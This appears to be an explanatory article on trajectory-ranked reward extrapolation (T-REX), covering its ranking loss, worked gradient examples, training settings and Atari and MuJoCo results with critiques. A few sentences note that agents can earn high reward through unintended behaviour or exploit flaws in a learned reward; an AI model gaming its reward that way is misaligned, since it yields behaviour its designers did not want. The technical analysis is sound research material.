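# Trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX) and its Atari and MuJoCo results

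## What problem do ranked demonstrations solve?

Trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX) is a machine learning method that infers the goal of a task from a few recorded attempts, ranked from worst to best, and then trains an agent to pursue that goal. Brown, Goo and colleagues proposed it in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) because earlier methods rarely did much better than the examples they learned from. Their agents outscored the best example in seven of the eight Atari video games tested.

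### Agents, rewards and demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its current situation, the *state*, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the *reward*. In the game Breakout, the state is roughly what the screen shows, the actions are joystick movements, and the reward is the number of points just scored. The agent chooses its actions using a *policy*, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states in one run of the task, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over that run. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the expected return.

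The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for how the state changes after each action, a reward function *r*, and a discount factor γ, typically a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The quality of a policy π is its expected discounted return, J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

All of this assumes that someone has written down *r*. In a video game, the score can serve as *r*. For driving a car, the designer would need an exhaustive list of desirable behaviours and a weight for each, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give scrambling an egg as another task whose reward is hard to write down, and warn that a rough hand-written substitute often produces behaviour that earns a high reward but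 isn't what anyone wanted.

An alternative is to show the agent what to do. A *demonstration* is a trajectory given to the agent as an example of an attempt at the task. The demonstrator may be a person or another program, and may be quite bad at the task.

### Why learners stop at the demonstrator's level

The most direct way to use a demonstration is to copy it. Behavioural cloning does this by training a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. This can work well, and Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, cite a quadrotor that learned to fly down a forest trail this way. But the training data contain no information about whether an action was good. If a novice driver brakes too late at every corner, a perfect clone will too. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations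 in Atari*, state that an agent that learns by imitation cannot significantly exceed human performance.

Agents trained by behavioral cloning often perform worse than their demonstrator. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute this to compounding error. A small mistake puts the agent in a state the demonstrator never visited, where it has no example to copy and is likely to make another mistake.

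Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks more promising because it infers a reward function from the demonstrator's behaviour and leaves ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy, which could in principle be better than anything in the demonstrations. However, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the 2000 paper in which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem, defines it as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The algorithm treats the demonstrator's actions as optimal and searches for a reward that would make them so. If the demonstrator performed badly, a successful search finds a reward under which that bad performance is optimal, and an agent that maximises this reward will also perform badly.

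Ho and Ermon proved an exact version of this for one widely used variant, maximum causal entropy IRL. It searches for a reward that puts the demonstrator as far as possible ahead of competing policies, with a bonus for policies whose actions are more random. They compare behaviours using the *occupancy measure* ρ(s, a), which is how often, with discounting, a policy reaches state *s* and takes action *a* there. They showed that if the reward can be any function, and no penalty favours some functions over others, then reinforcement learning on the resulting reward finds a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure.

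The learner therefore can't do better than the demonstrator. The expected return of a policy is the sum of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same return under every reward function, including the true one that the demonstrator was failing to maximise. The proof treats the inferred rewards as Lagrange multipliers on the constraint that the learner's occupancy must equal the demonstrator's at every state and action. Practical algorithms have only a finite sample of the demonstrator's behaviour and penalise some reward functions, so the match is approximate, but they still aim to match the demonstrator.

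This ceiling is not strict. Brown and colleagues accept that maximum entropy methods tolerate occasional mistakes in otherwise good demonstrations. They also cite a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner is guaranteed to beat its demonstrator if it knows beforehand whether each feature of a state adds to or subtracts from the true reward. Extra information can therefore raise the ceiling, but a practical method needs information that people can supply easily. The sign of every relevant feature is hard to specify when the input is a screen of pixels.

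### What a single comparison rules out

A reward function that is zero everywhere gives every trajectory a return of zero. No policy is then better than any other, so every demonstration is optimal. This reward function is a formally correct solution to the IRL problem, but it is useless. IRL algorithms therefore need an additional rule for choosing among the many rewards that fit the demonstrations, such as the entropy bonus above.

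Now suppose the learner also knows that trajectory B was better than trajectory A. A reward function that accounts for this has to give B a larger return than A, and zero is not larger than zero. One ranked pair is enough to eliminate the all-zero reward. A constant reward of 1 per step fails too, provided the two runs are equally long. (If B happens to be longer, the constant reward passes, so trajectory length needs watching in any method of this kind.)

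Brown and colleagues write that standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) seeks a reward function that "justifies" the demonstrations, while T-REX seeks one that "explains" their ranking. A neural network scores each state, and a logistic loss on pairs of trajectories trains it to give the higher-ranked trajectory a larger total score. A reinforcement learning agent then maximises the learned reward. The procedure requires only that the best demonstration be better than the others, not that it be good.

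Ranking makes poor demonstrations useful. An imitator that copies a bad run learns bad habits, but a reward network trained on rankings needs bad runs to compare with better ones. Brown and colleagues argue that demonstrations of varied quality also cover more of the state space, so the network learns what to avoid as well as what to do. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of demonstrations, and the twelve they used for each Atari game yield 66 ordered pairs.

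A ranking makes it possible for the agent to surpass the demonstrator but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose three runs of a walking robot cover one, two and three metres. A reward for forward progress puts them in the right order, and an agent that maximises it will keep walking past the three-metre mark. A reward for being close to the three-metre mark produces the same order, but an agent that maximises it will stop there. The ranking alone therefore doesn't ensure *extrapolation*, which here means correctly ranking trajectories that are better than any demonstration. Brown and colleagues concede that their network could overfit to the rankings. They argue from empirical results that it mostly does not, and suggest, without claiming to have shown it, that the large number of pairwise constraints limits overfitting.

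### From live questions to a fixed ranking

Researchers were already learning rewards from comparisons before T-REX appeared in 2019. Earlier work on preferences mostly used rewards that were weighted sums of hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues extended the approach to deep neural networks, and T-REX uses a similar loss function.

In their system, a person watches pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent's behaviour as it trains and says which clip in each pair is better. A network learns a reward from these answers, the agent trains on the current version of that reward, and the person compares new clips. An answer typically took three to five seconds, and a task needed several hundred to several thousand answers, or between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, but somebody has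 to be available while training runs.

Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations to this loop. Their agent starts by imitating an expert, then improves using a reward learned from comparisons. The fullest schedule used 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest during training. In most of the experiments, a program made the comparisons using the game's score, in place of a human judge. The agents surpassed the demonstrator in two of nine games. Brown and colleagues attribute the frequent shortfall to a term in the training objective that favours the demonstrator's actions over the alternatives, which again limits the agent to the demonstrator's level of performance.

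T-REX drops two of these requirements. People rank the demonstrations before training and don't have to give any feedback afterwards. The learner also needs only the states in each demonstration, not the actions, which helps with video, where the button presses or motor commands are usually missing. The method does require a ranking, but it can be approximate, and people can produce it however they like, such as by comparing runs in pairs or rating each one on a scale.

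Christiano and colleagues reported that collecting feedback during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. T-REX fixes the reward before the agent begins training, so if the agent then reaches states that the network wrongly scores highly, there is no further human feedback to correct the error.

The need for a ranking is also a restriction. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, observe that ranking methods don't apply when there is no strict preference, for example when two demonstrators are equally skilled but specialise in different tasks. Their alternative requires an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum, which may be no easier to obtain. They still describe a single optimal demonstrator as the typical assumption in IRL, so the problem that T-REX addressed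 in 2019 remains.

### Test beds with a hidden score

Brown and colleagues tested the method in two settings that reinforcement learning researchers already used heavily. One was a set of games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software that turns these games into reinforcement learning problems. The agent sees the 160-by-210-pixel screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The reward is normally the change in score from one frame to the next. The games are simple by modern standards, but they vary a good deal, and their designers, who weren't thinking about machine learning, didn't tailor them to a particular algorithm.

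The other setting was MuJoCo, a physics simulator that Todorov, Erez and Tassa (2012) introduced for controlling simulated bodies. The task was to make three of these bodies move forward as fast as possible without falling: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Here the state is a list of numbers describing the body's position and motion, not an image.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of three other algorithms that recur in the experiments, is a general reinforcement learning method from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It alternates between gathering experience and updating the policy. Large updates tend to destroy what the policy has already learned, so PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability much in one round (by more than about 20%, in the version that worked best). Brown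 and colleagues used partly trained PPO agents to supply the demonstrations, and later used PPO to train the final policies on the learned reward.

The remaining two are imitation methods that served as baselines. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), from Torabi and colleagues, handles recordings that lack actions. The agent first moves at random to learn which action leads from one state to the next, then uses this knowledge to guess the demonstrator's actions and clones them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from Ho and Ermon, trains a discriminator network to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, while the agent network learns to make the two harder to tell apart. GAIL needs the demonstrator's actions. Both baselines aim to match the demonstrator, so they show how agents perform on the same tasks when the demonstrator's performance limits their own.

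T-REX is meant for tasks without a reward function, but testing it on tasks that have one lets researchers measure how well it works. For scrambling an egg, a researcher can only look at the result and judge it. In a game, the researcher can withhold the true reward from the learner, let it infer a substitute, and then grade the finished policy by the real score. The researcher can also run a stricter test by checking whether the learned reward rises with the true one on trajectories much better than any demonstration. For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues also masked the score and the number of remaining lives on the screen, since a network that could see the score would have little left to infer.

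In the main experiments, Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by their true returns, so the learner received the correct order of the scores but not the scores themselves. These experiments therefore measure how well T-REX performs with a perfect ranking. Separate tests used rankings from human judges and rankings with deliberate errors.

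## How does a ranking become a reward function?

T-REX turns reward learning into a classification problem: the network has to predict which of two stretches of recorded behaviour came from the higher-ranked demonstration. Because it predicts by adding up its scores for individual states, a network that predicts well also supplies a reward for every state. The steps are:

1. Rank the demonstrations from worst to best.
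2. Pick two demonstrations at random and cut a stretch of equal length from each.
3. Run every state in both stretches through the network and add up the outputs for each stretch.
4. Convert the two totals into a probability that the stretch from the higher-ranked demonstration is the better one, and compute the loss.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss, and repeat with other pairs.
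6. Freeze the network and train a policy with PPO, using the network's output as the reward.

Brown and colleagues call the stretches in step 2 partial trajectories, or *snippets* for short. Steps 1 to 5 need no access to the game or simulator, because the network trains entirely on recordings.

### Turning two totals into a probability

Write r̂(s) for the network's score for state *s*, and R for the total over a snippet. Let snippet A come from the worse demonstration and snippet B from the better one. The probability that B is better is then

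P = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(B) − R(A)))).

The second form depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues used the same formula for their Atari agents and liken it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

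The loss penalises the network for giving a low probability to the correct order:

L(θ) = −Σ log [ exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, log is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all training pairs, with A always the lower-ranked member. This is a cross-entropy loss, the standard choice for training classifiers. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), which introduced the successor method D-REX, writes the loss as an average over pairs instead of a sum, which doesn't change the best-fitting weights.

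As a baseline, a reward of zero for every state gives the correct ranking of each pair a probability of 0.5. The loss is then log 2, or about 0.693, per pair, the same as chance. To do better, the network has to find features of the states that correlate with rank.

The loss uses only the order of the demonstrations, so a pair of runs that scored 30 and 600 gets the same label as a pair that scored 30 and 31. The loss also adds up the rewards within a snippet without discounting, so an event in the last frame counts as much as one in the first.

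### One comparison worked through

Suppose the network gives the worse snippet a total of 0.6 and the better snippet 1.6. The difference is 1.0, so P = 0.731 and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. The network already ranks the snippets correctly, but training will still widen the difference because the loss keeps falling as P approaches 1.

Differentiating the loss for this pair gives

∇L = −(1 − P) · [ Σ ∇r̂(s) over states in B − Σ ∇r̂(s) over states in A ].

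Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction to ∇L. This pushes up the predicted reward of every state in the better snippet with a strength of 1 − P = 0.269, and pushes down the predicted reward of every state in the worse snippet equally strongly. As the network assigns a higher probability P to the correct order, 1 − P shrinks and the pair has less influence on the weights.

As a numerical example, suppose a table with one reward per state replaces the network. If each snippet has 50 states, all different, and the step size is 0.01, one update adds about 0.0027 to the reward of each state in B and subtracts the same amount from each state in A. B's total rises to 1.73, A's falls to 0.47, the probability rises to 0.78, and the loss falls to 0.25.

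If the training data instead list the 0.6 snippet as the better one, the network gives that order a probability of only 0.269, and the loss is 1.313. The pushes reverse direction, raising the predicted rewards of the states in the 0.6 snippet and lowering those in the 1.6 snippet. They are also 2.7 times as large, because the multiplier is now 0.731. A confident mistake moves the weights more than a correct prediction does, but the multiplier can never exceed 1, which limits the damage any one wrong label can do.

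The update doesn't identify which of the 50 states made the better snippet better. A frame in which the player scores gets the same push as a frame in which nothing happens. Differences between states emerge over thousands of pairs. If a state appears equally often in good and bad runs, its reward is pushed up about as often as down, and if it appears once in each snippet of a pair, the two pushes cancel exactly. A state that appears mostly in the better runs gains reward over time.

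The network uses the same weights to score every state, so raising the score of one screen also raises the scores of screens that resemble it. The network can therefore give a sensible score to a state that no demonstration contains, which makes extrapolation possible. Shared weights can also spread a mistake, because the loss encourages the network to use any feature that correlates with rank, even if that feature had nothing to do with why one run was better.

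### Why cut the demonstrations into snippets?

The 66 ranked pairs available for each Atari game are far too few to train a network on images. Pairing snippets of the demonstrations gives many more training examples. In the MuJoCo experiments, each demonstration was 1,000 steps long and each snippet 50, so a snippet could start at any of 951 points, and two demonstrations yielded about 904,000 possible snippet pairs. The smallest MuJoCo sets had nine demonstrations, or 36 ranked pairs, which gave more than 32 million possible snippet pairs.

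These snippet pairs contain much less information than their number suggests, because many overlap and all of their labels come from the same 36 comparisons.

Using snippets also introduces errors, because each one inherits the rank of the whole run. Suppose two Breakout runs score 30 and 5. The better run includes many stretches in which the ball only drifts back towards the paddle, and the worse run includes a few in which it hits a brick. A pair made of one stretch of each kind gets the wrong label. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are noisy, and accept this in order to train an expressive network on so few demonstrations.

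The logistic loss can tolerate a lot of such noise. Suppose the inherited label is right 80% of the time for snippet pairs of one kind. If P is the predicted probability that the better snippet wins, the average loss is −0.8 log P − 0.2 log(1 − P). This is smallest at P = 0.8, where the better snippet's predicted return is higher by log 4, or about 1.39. With perfectly clean labels, the loss would keep falling as this gap grew. Mislabelling therefore narrows the gap between good and bad snippets, and reverses it only if more than half of the labels are wrong.

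More than half of the snippet labels can be wrong when the runs differ in length. Suppose one game lasts 1,000 observations and scores 10 points, while another lasts 3,000 and scores 15. The longer game ranks higher, so the labels favor its snippets, but a 50-observation snippet from it contains a quarter of a point on average, compared with half a point for the shorter game. The problem doesn't arise for the MuJoCo demonstrations, which all have the same length, but Atari games end at different times.

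*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) avoids this by estimating a return for each whole trajectory and giving each snippet a share in proportion to its length, so the shorter game's snippets would get the higher target. But this requires an estimate of how good each run was, which a ranking alone doesn't provide.

### Starting the better snippet later

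For MuJoCo, the snippets start at random points. For Atari, Brown and colleagues first draw a snippet from the worse trajectory, then require the equally long snippet from the better trajectory to start at the same time step or later.

They found that this worked better than unrestricted sampling and suggested two likely reasons. The first is that it removes comparisons between a late part of a bad run and an early part of a good one. In Breakout, even a poor player has usually cleared some bricks after a few minutes, while a good player has cleared none in the first few seconds. Labelling the untouched wall as better would teach the network the opposite of what it should learn. The second reason is that the restriction encourages rewards that rise steadily as the player gets further into the game. DI-engine's *TREX*, the documentation for an implementation in an open-source reinforcement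 learning library, justifies the rule on the grounds that later states in a trajectory are usually better than early ones.

Requiring that the better snippet never start earlier adds an assumption that isn't in the ranking. A reward function that only counts the time since the start of the game would order every Atari training pair correctly, except for ties when both snippets start at the same moment. This would be true for any ranking of the demonstrations, even a random one. The library's source code, *ding.reward_model.trex_reward_model*, draws the later start uniformly from the times that remain. For two runs of 1,000 observations and snippets of 50, the better snippet therefore starts about 240 observations later on average, which is a large hint about which snippet is ranked higher.

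The network isn't given the elapsed time, so it can use time only if the screen shows some sign of it. In Breakout, the number of missing bricks is such a sign, and relying on it does no harm because clearing bricks is also how the player scores. In a game where the screen changes over time for reasons unrelated to success, relying on such signs could produce a misleading reward. A low training loss on Atari is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the network has learned what separates good play from bad.

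### Networks and training settings

Brown and colleagues used a small network for each setting, and a separate procedure for the racing game Enduro. Their settings were:

| | MuJoCo | Atari, except Enduro | Enduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | List of numbers describing the body | Stack of four screen frames | Stack of four screen frames |
| Model | Five networks, each with three layers of 256 units | One network with four convolutional layers and a layer of 64 units | Same as other Atari games |
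| Training pairs | 5,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Length of each example | 50 steps | 50 to 100 observations | Full trajectory, down-sampled |
| Start of each example | Random | Better snippet no earlier than worse | Up to five frames cropped from the beginning |
| Training steps | 10,000, with 64 pairs in each | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

They trained all the networks with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

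In the MuJoCo experiments, each network trains for 10,000 steps of 64 pairs, drawn from a set of 5,000, so it sees each pair about 128 times. With that much repetition, a network could memorise accidents of the sample. Using five networks reduces this risk. Each trains separately on a different random set of pairs, and the agent receives the average of their outputs as its reward, so a quirk learned by only one network has a fifth of the effect it would have alone.

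The Atari network resembles the one that Ibarz and colleagues used. Its input is a stack of four frames because a single frame doesn't show which way anything is moving. The stack passes through four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns, such as an edge or a ball, wherever they occur. Each layer has 16 filters. The filter sizes are 7×7, 5×5, 3×3 and 3×3, and the filters move in steps of 3, 2, 1 and 1. A layer of 64 units then combines the patterns, and a single output gives the reward. With 84×84-pixel frames and no padding, the network has about 65,000 weights, very few for an image model.

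Brown and colleagues masked the score and remaining lives, along with other parts of the screen that track progress in some games. They hid the sector number and enemy ship count in Beam Rider, the oxygen meter and number of divers found in Seaquest, and the power level and inventory in Hero. In Enduro, they covered the half of the dashboard that shows the car's position in the race.

For Enduro, Brown and colleagues compared whole runs because training on short snippets produced a policy that scored no points. They shortened each run by keeping one frame in every three to six, with the interval chosen at random. This and random cropping at the start produced many slightly different versions of the same twelve runs. Comparing whole runs avoids the problem with snippet labels because the rank applies directly to what the network compares.

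### The reward has no fixed zero

Adding a constant *c* to the reward of every state raises the total for a snippet with *n* states by c·n. If both snippets have *n* states, the difference between their totals is unchanged. In the worked example, with 50 states per snippet and c = 0.1, the totals go from 0.6 and 1.6 to 5.6 and 6.6, but the probability is still 0.731 and the loss is still 0.313.

Equal-length comparisons can't determine the offset of the learned reward. The network's final layer includes a bias, a single number added to every output. Its gradient is zero because the 50 positive contributions from one snippet cancel the 50 negative contributions from the other, so the bias keeps its random starting value. The other weights can still shift the average output, but the loss doesn't depend on that average.

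An arbitrary offset is harmless if every episode has the same length, since it adds the same amount to every policy's return. It matters when the agent's behaviour affects how long the episode lasts. For example, an agent might be able to either lose its last life now or carry on for 100 more frames, each worth 0.02. Carrying on earns 2, so the agent should survive. Subtracting 0.05 from every reward doesn't change how well the reward function fits the rankings, but carrying on then earns −3, so the agent should lose its life as soon as possible.

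In the full-trajectory method for Enduro, the two runs may differ in length. DI-engine's code, for example, doesn't trim them to match. Adding a positive constant to every state's reward then raises the longer run's total by more. If the better runs tend to be longer, training can lower the loss by raising the reward of every state, which rewards the agent for lasting longer.

A penalty on large outputs would fix the reward's offset by favouring rewards close to zero. Ibarz and colleagues trained with one. DI-engine's code includes a similar term but sets its weight to zero. Brown and colleagues describe no such penalty, so any processing they applied to the network's output before passing it to PPO also determined the offset.

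### What the agent receives

The scale of the learned reward reflects how consistent the labels are and has no connection with points or metres. The loss depends on this scale because doubling every reward makes the network's predictions more confident. Ibarz and colleagues call the scale arbitrary and note that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to it. They rescaled the reward every 100,000 agent steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value they found by experiment.

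For MuJoCo, Brown and colleagues divided each network's output by its standard deviation so that no single network would dominate the average of the five. This puts the outputs on a common scale but doesn't remove each network's arbitrary offset.

Brown and colleagues then added the control penalty from OpenAI Gym, the software package that supplied the three locomotion tasks. The penalty lowers the reward when the agent applies large forces at its joints. They describe it as a standard safety prior in robotics and report that an agent trained on the penalty alone doesn't learn to move forward, which rules it out as the source of the locomotion. Still, part of the final reward came from a hand-written formula that wasn't derived from the demonstrations. This formula depends on the agent's actions, which the learned reward ignores.

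For Atari, T-REX passes the network's output through a sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The stated purpose was to reduce problems with reward scale, and the sigmoid does prevent extreme values from destabilising PPO.

The sigmoid makes every reward positive, so each additional frame adds to the return. This gives the agent an incentive to stay alive, which might by itself raise scores in some games. The sigmoid can also change which trajectory has the highest return. For example, if one two-state run has learned rewards of 8 and −2 and another has 2 and 2, their totals are 6 and 4, so the first ranks higher. After the sigmoid, the totals are 1.12 and 1.76, so the second ranks higher. PPO maximises the reward after the sigmoid, which was not checked against the rankings during training.

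After the sigmoid, the arbitrary offset also no longer adds the same constant to every reward. Two states with learned rewards of 0 and 1 receive 0.50 and 0.73. If the network's outputs were all 5 units higher, the ranking loss would be identical, but the same two states would receive 0.993 and 0.998, a difference about 55 times smaller. The agent would then have little signal to distinguish good states from bad ones.

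The learned reward then serves as the training signal for ordinary reinforcement learning. Brown and colleagues trained PPO for 50 million frames on each Atari game, using the default settings of a public implementation. Other algorithms can use the same reward. *TROFI* (2025), for instance, uses *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on existing data. It learns a reward with the T-REX loss from a ranked subset of a fixed collection of recordings, then uses that reward to label every state in the full collection.

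### Can correct comparisons produce the wrong reward?

Kim and colleagues proved in May 2026 that a ranking loss of this type can lead to a very bad reward function even when every comparison is correct. Their example is a *bandit*, a reinforcement learning problem with a single state, in which the agent takes one action, gets a reward and stops. It has three actions, and the true reward is 1 for action 1 and 0 for actions 2 and 3.

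Four demonstrators supply the data. A good demonstrator always takes action 1. Two mediocre demonstrators take action 1 with a small probability ρ and otherwise take action 2. A bad demonstrator always takes action 3. Their average true rewards are 1, ρ, ρ and 0. The learner receives comparisons that rank the good demonstrator and each mediocre one above the bad one. It must assign the three actions non-negative rewards that add up to 1, a convention Kim and colleagues use throughout their analysis.

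Suppose ρ is 1%. Under the true reward (1, 0, 0), the mediocre demonstrators average 0.01, barely more than the bad one. The two comparisons between them and the bad demonstrator each have a loss of 0.688, close to that of a coin-flip prediction. The comparison between the good and bad demonstrators has a loss of 0.313, for a total of 1.69. Under the reward (0, 1, 0), the mediocre demonstrators average 0.99, and the loss on each of their comparisons falls to 0.316. The good and bad demonstrators tie at zero, which gives a loss of 0.693. The total is 1.33, so the wrong reward fits better.

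Kim and colleagues show that (0, 1, 0) is the best-fitting reward when ρ is small, which under their condition means up to about 5%. An agent that maximises this reward will always take action 2 and earn nothing, even though one of the four demonstrators was already behaving perfectly.

The result depends heavily on which comparisons are missing. The data don't include comparisons between the good demonstrator and the mediocre ones, so the learner has no direct evidence that action 1 is better than action 2. Because the total amount of reward is fixed, the loss is lowest when the learner favours the action that helps with two comparisons over the one that helps mainly with the third. If the two missing comparisons are added and nothing else in the example changes, the true reward becomes the best fit, with a total loss of 2.32, compared with 3.94 for (0, 1, 0).

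In Brown and colleagues' experiments, T-REX sampled pairs from the whole ranking, so it compared the best demonstration with the middling ones as well as the worst. It also didn't force the rewards to add up to a fixed total. Removing that constraint alone wouldn't have fixed the learner's problem in the bandit, because rewards of (10, 10, 0) satisfy all three of the original comparisons almost perfectly and still leave the agent indifferent between the best action and a worthless one.

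The counterexample therefore exposes a problem with incomplete comparisons more than with rankings. Correct labels aren't sufficient, because the choice of pairs, and how often each demonstrator appears in them, can determine which reward the method selects. This could matter when people do the ranking, since Brown and colleagues discarded pairs on which their human judges reached no clear verdict. The counterexample doesn't show that a complete ranking would fail in the same bandit, or how often the problem occurs in practice. Kim and colleagues left the ranking method out of their grid-world experiment, partly because it performed worse than the two methods they reported, but they gave no figures for it.

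## How far did the simulated robots outrun their demonstrations?

In seven of the eight locomotion tests, the agents trained with T-REX travelled 1.4 to 4.1 times as far as the best demonstration. In the remaining test, on the four-legged Ant, the agent covered less than a seventh of the best demonstration's distance. One agent travelled almost four times as far as its best demonstration, but only a quarter as far as an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward.

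### Demonstrations from an unfinished training run

Brown and colleagues produced the demonstrations by training a PPO agent on the true reward for 500 updates, or 64,000 simulated steps. They saved a copy of the policy after every fifth update and ran each copy for 1,000 steps. This gave about 100 trajectories of varying quality for each robot.

They then sorted the trajectories by true return and kept only the worst ones, in groups they called *stages*. For HalfCheetah, stage 1 contained the worst 9 trajectories, stage 2 the worst 12 and stage 3 the worst 24. For Hopper, the numbers were 9, 12 and 18. Ant had only two stages, with the worst 12 and the worst 40.

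Each stage after the first contains all the demonstrations from the stage before and adds some better ones. Stage 2 of HalfCheetah has only three more trajectories than stage 1, but the robot travelled 44.98 units in its best demonstration, compared with 12.52 in stage 1.

Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by return but judged the final policies by distance, the position of the robot's body along the forward axis at the end of a run. The true return is closely related to distance but also includes a penalty for large forces at the joints.

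For every stage, Brown and colleagues trained PPO on the learned reward five times, ran each resulting policy five times, and averaged the 25 runs. They don't mention repeating the earlier steps with new demonstrations or newly trained reward networks. The reported standard deviations therefore seem to measure how much PPO varies when it trains on one particular learned reward, but not how much the result depends on which demonstrations were used.

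Of the two imitation baselines, BCO trained on only the best demonstration in each stage, while GAIL trained on all of them. (An appendix describes BCO as training on the full set, but the network described there takes Atari frames, so that description probably applies to the Atari experiments.) GAIL was therefore mostly imitating runs worse than the best demonstration, which it had to beat.

### Distances at every stage

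The table gives the average distance travelled, with standard deviations for T-REX. The last two columns compare T-REX with the best demonstration and with a PPO agent trained on the true reward.

| Body and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | PPO on true reward | T-REX / best demonstration | T-REX / PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 ± 1.89 | 7.71 | 7.39 | 199.11 | 3.7 | 24% |
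| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 ± 10.96 | 23.59 | 8.42 | 199.11 | 1.4 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 ± 3.84 | 57.13 | 26.28 | 199.11 | 1.6 | 72% |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 ± 3.21 | 3.52 | 8.09 | 15.94 | 4.1 | 95% |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 ± 1.68 | 4.41 | 10.99 | 15.94 | 1.9 | 63% |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 ± 0.37 | 4.58 | 12.63 | 15.94 | 2.0 | 99% |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 ± 2.86 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 182.23 | 3.2 | 3% |
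| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 ± 2.50 | 26.56 | 5.84 | 182.23 | 0.13 | 4% |

BCO never matched the best demonstration. GAIL fell short of it on HalfCheetah and Ant, often by a wide margin, but beat it in all three Hopper stages, by factors of 2.2, 2.0 and 1.6. GAIL's Hopper results are a clear exception to Brown and colleagues' statement that both baselines, being imitators, usually fail to beat even the average demonstration.

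At stage 2 of Hopper, GAIL also travelled slightly farther than T-REX, 10.99 to 10.10. The difference is smaller than either method's standard deviation, so it can reasonably be called a tie. Brown and colleagues don't explain how an imitation method could double its demonstrator's distance. It may have copied a poor gait but stayed upright for longer. Whatever the reason, beating the demonstrations on Hopper isn't enough to show that a method has inferred the goal. T-REX's lead over GAIL at stage 1 (15.13 to 8.09) and stage 3 (15.80 to 12.63) is better evidence that it did.

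The Hopper results are also oddly uneven. Stage 2 has every demonstration from stage 1 plus three better ones, yet the T-REX agent's distance fell from 15.13 to 10.10. The drop may come from chance differences in how the reward networks trained, which wouldn't show up in five repetitions of PPO on the same reward. The individual ratios therefore deserve less confidence than the overall finding that T-REX beat the best demonstration in all six HalfCheetah and Hopper stages.

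### Better than the demonstrations, or close to the best achievable?

According to the 2019 paper's abstract, T-REX's performance is "often more than twice" that of the best demonstration. In the locomotion tests, it more than doubled the best demonstration in three of the eight stages. Each was a stage 1, where the demonstrations were worst and a high ratio was therefore easier to reach.

Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral dissertation, makes a related point precisely. He considers a learned reward that is a weighted sum of features of the state, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The features can be complex, such as the activations of a neural network. He proves that the learner is certain to beat the demonstrations' average return if

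J(π\*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ).

Here J(π\*) is the true return of the best possible policy and J(D) is the average true return of the demonstrations, so the left side is how much the demonstrations could be improved on. On the right, ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference in any feature's discounted total between the trained policy and the best possible one.

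Worse demonstrations make the left side larger, so the learner can tolerate more error. But even a small reward error matters. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the reward for a single state adds 2 to the right side. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner can beat its demonstrator without meeting it. It also concerns the average demonstration, whereas the table uses the best one. Here it mainly helps explain why very poor demonstrations are easy to beat even with an inaccurate reward.

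PPO trained on the true reward is a more demanding comparison than the best demonstration. At stage 1 of HalfCheetah, T-REX went 3.7 times as far as the best demonstration but only 24% as far as PPO. At stage 3 of Hopper, T-REX only doubled the best demonstration's distance, but this result is more impressive because PPO did not do noticeably better.

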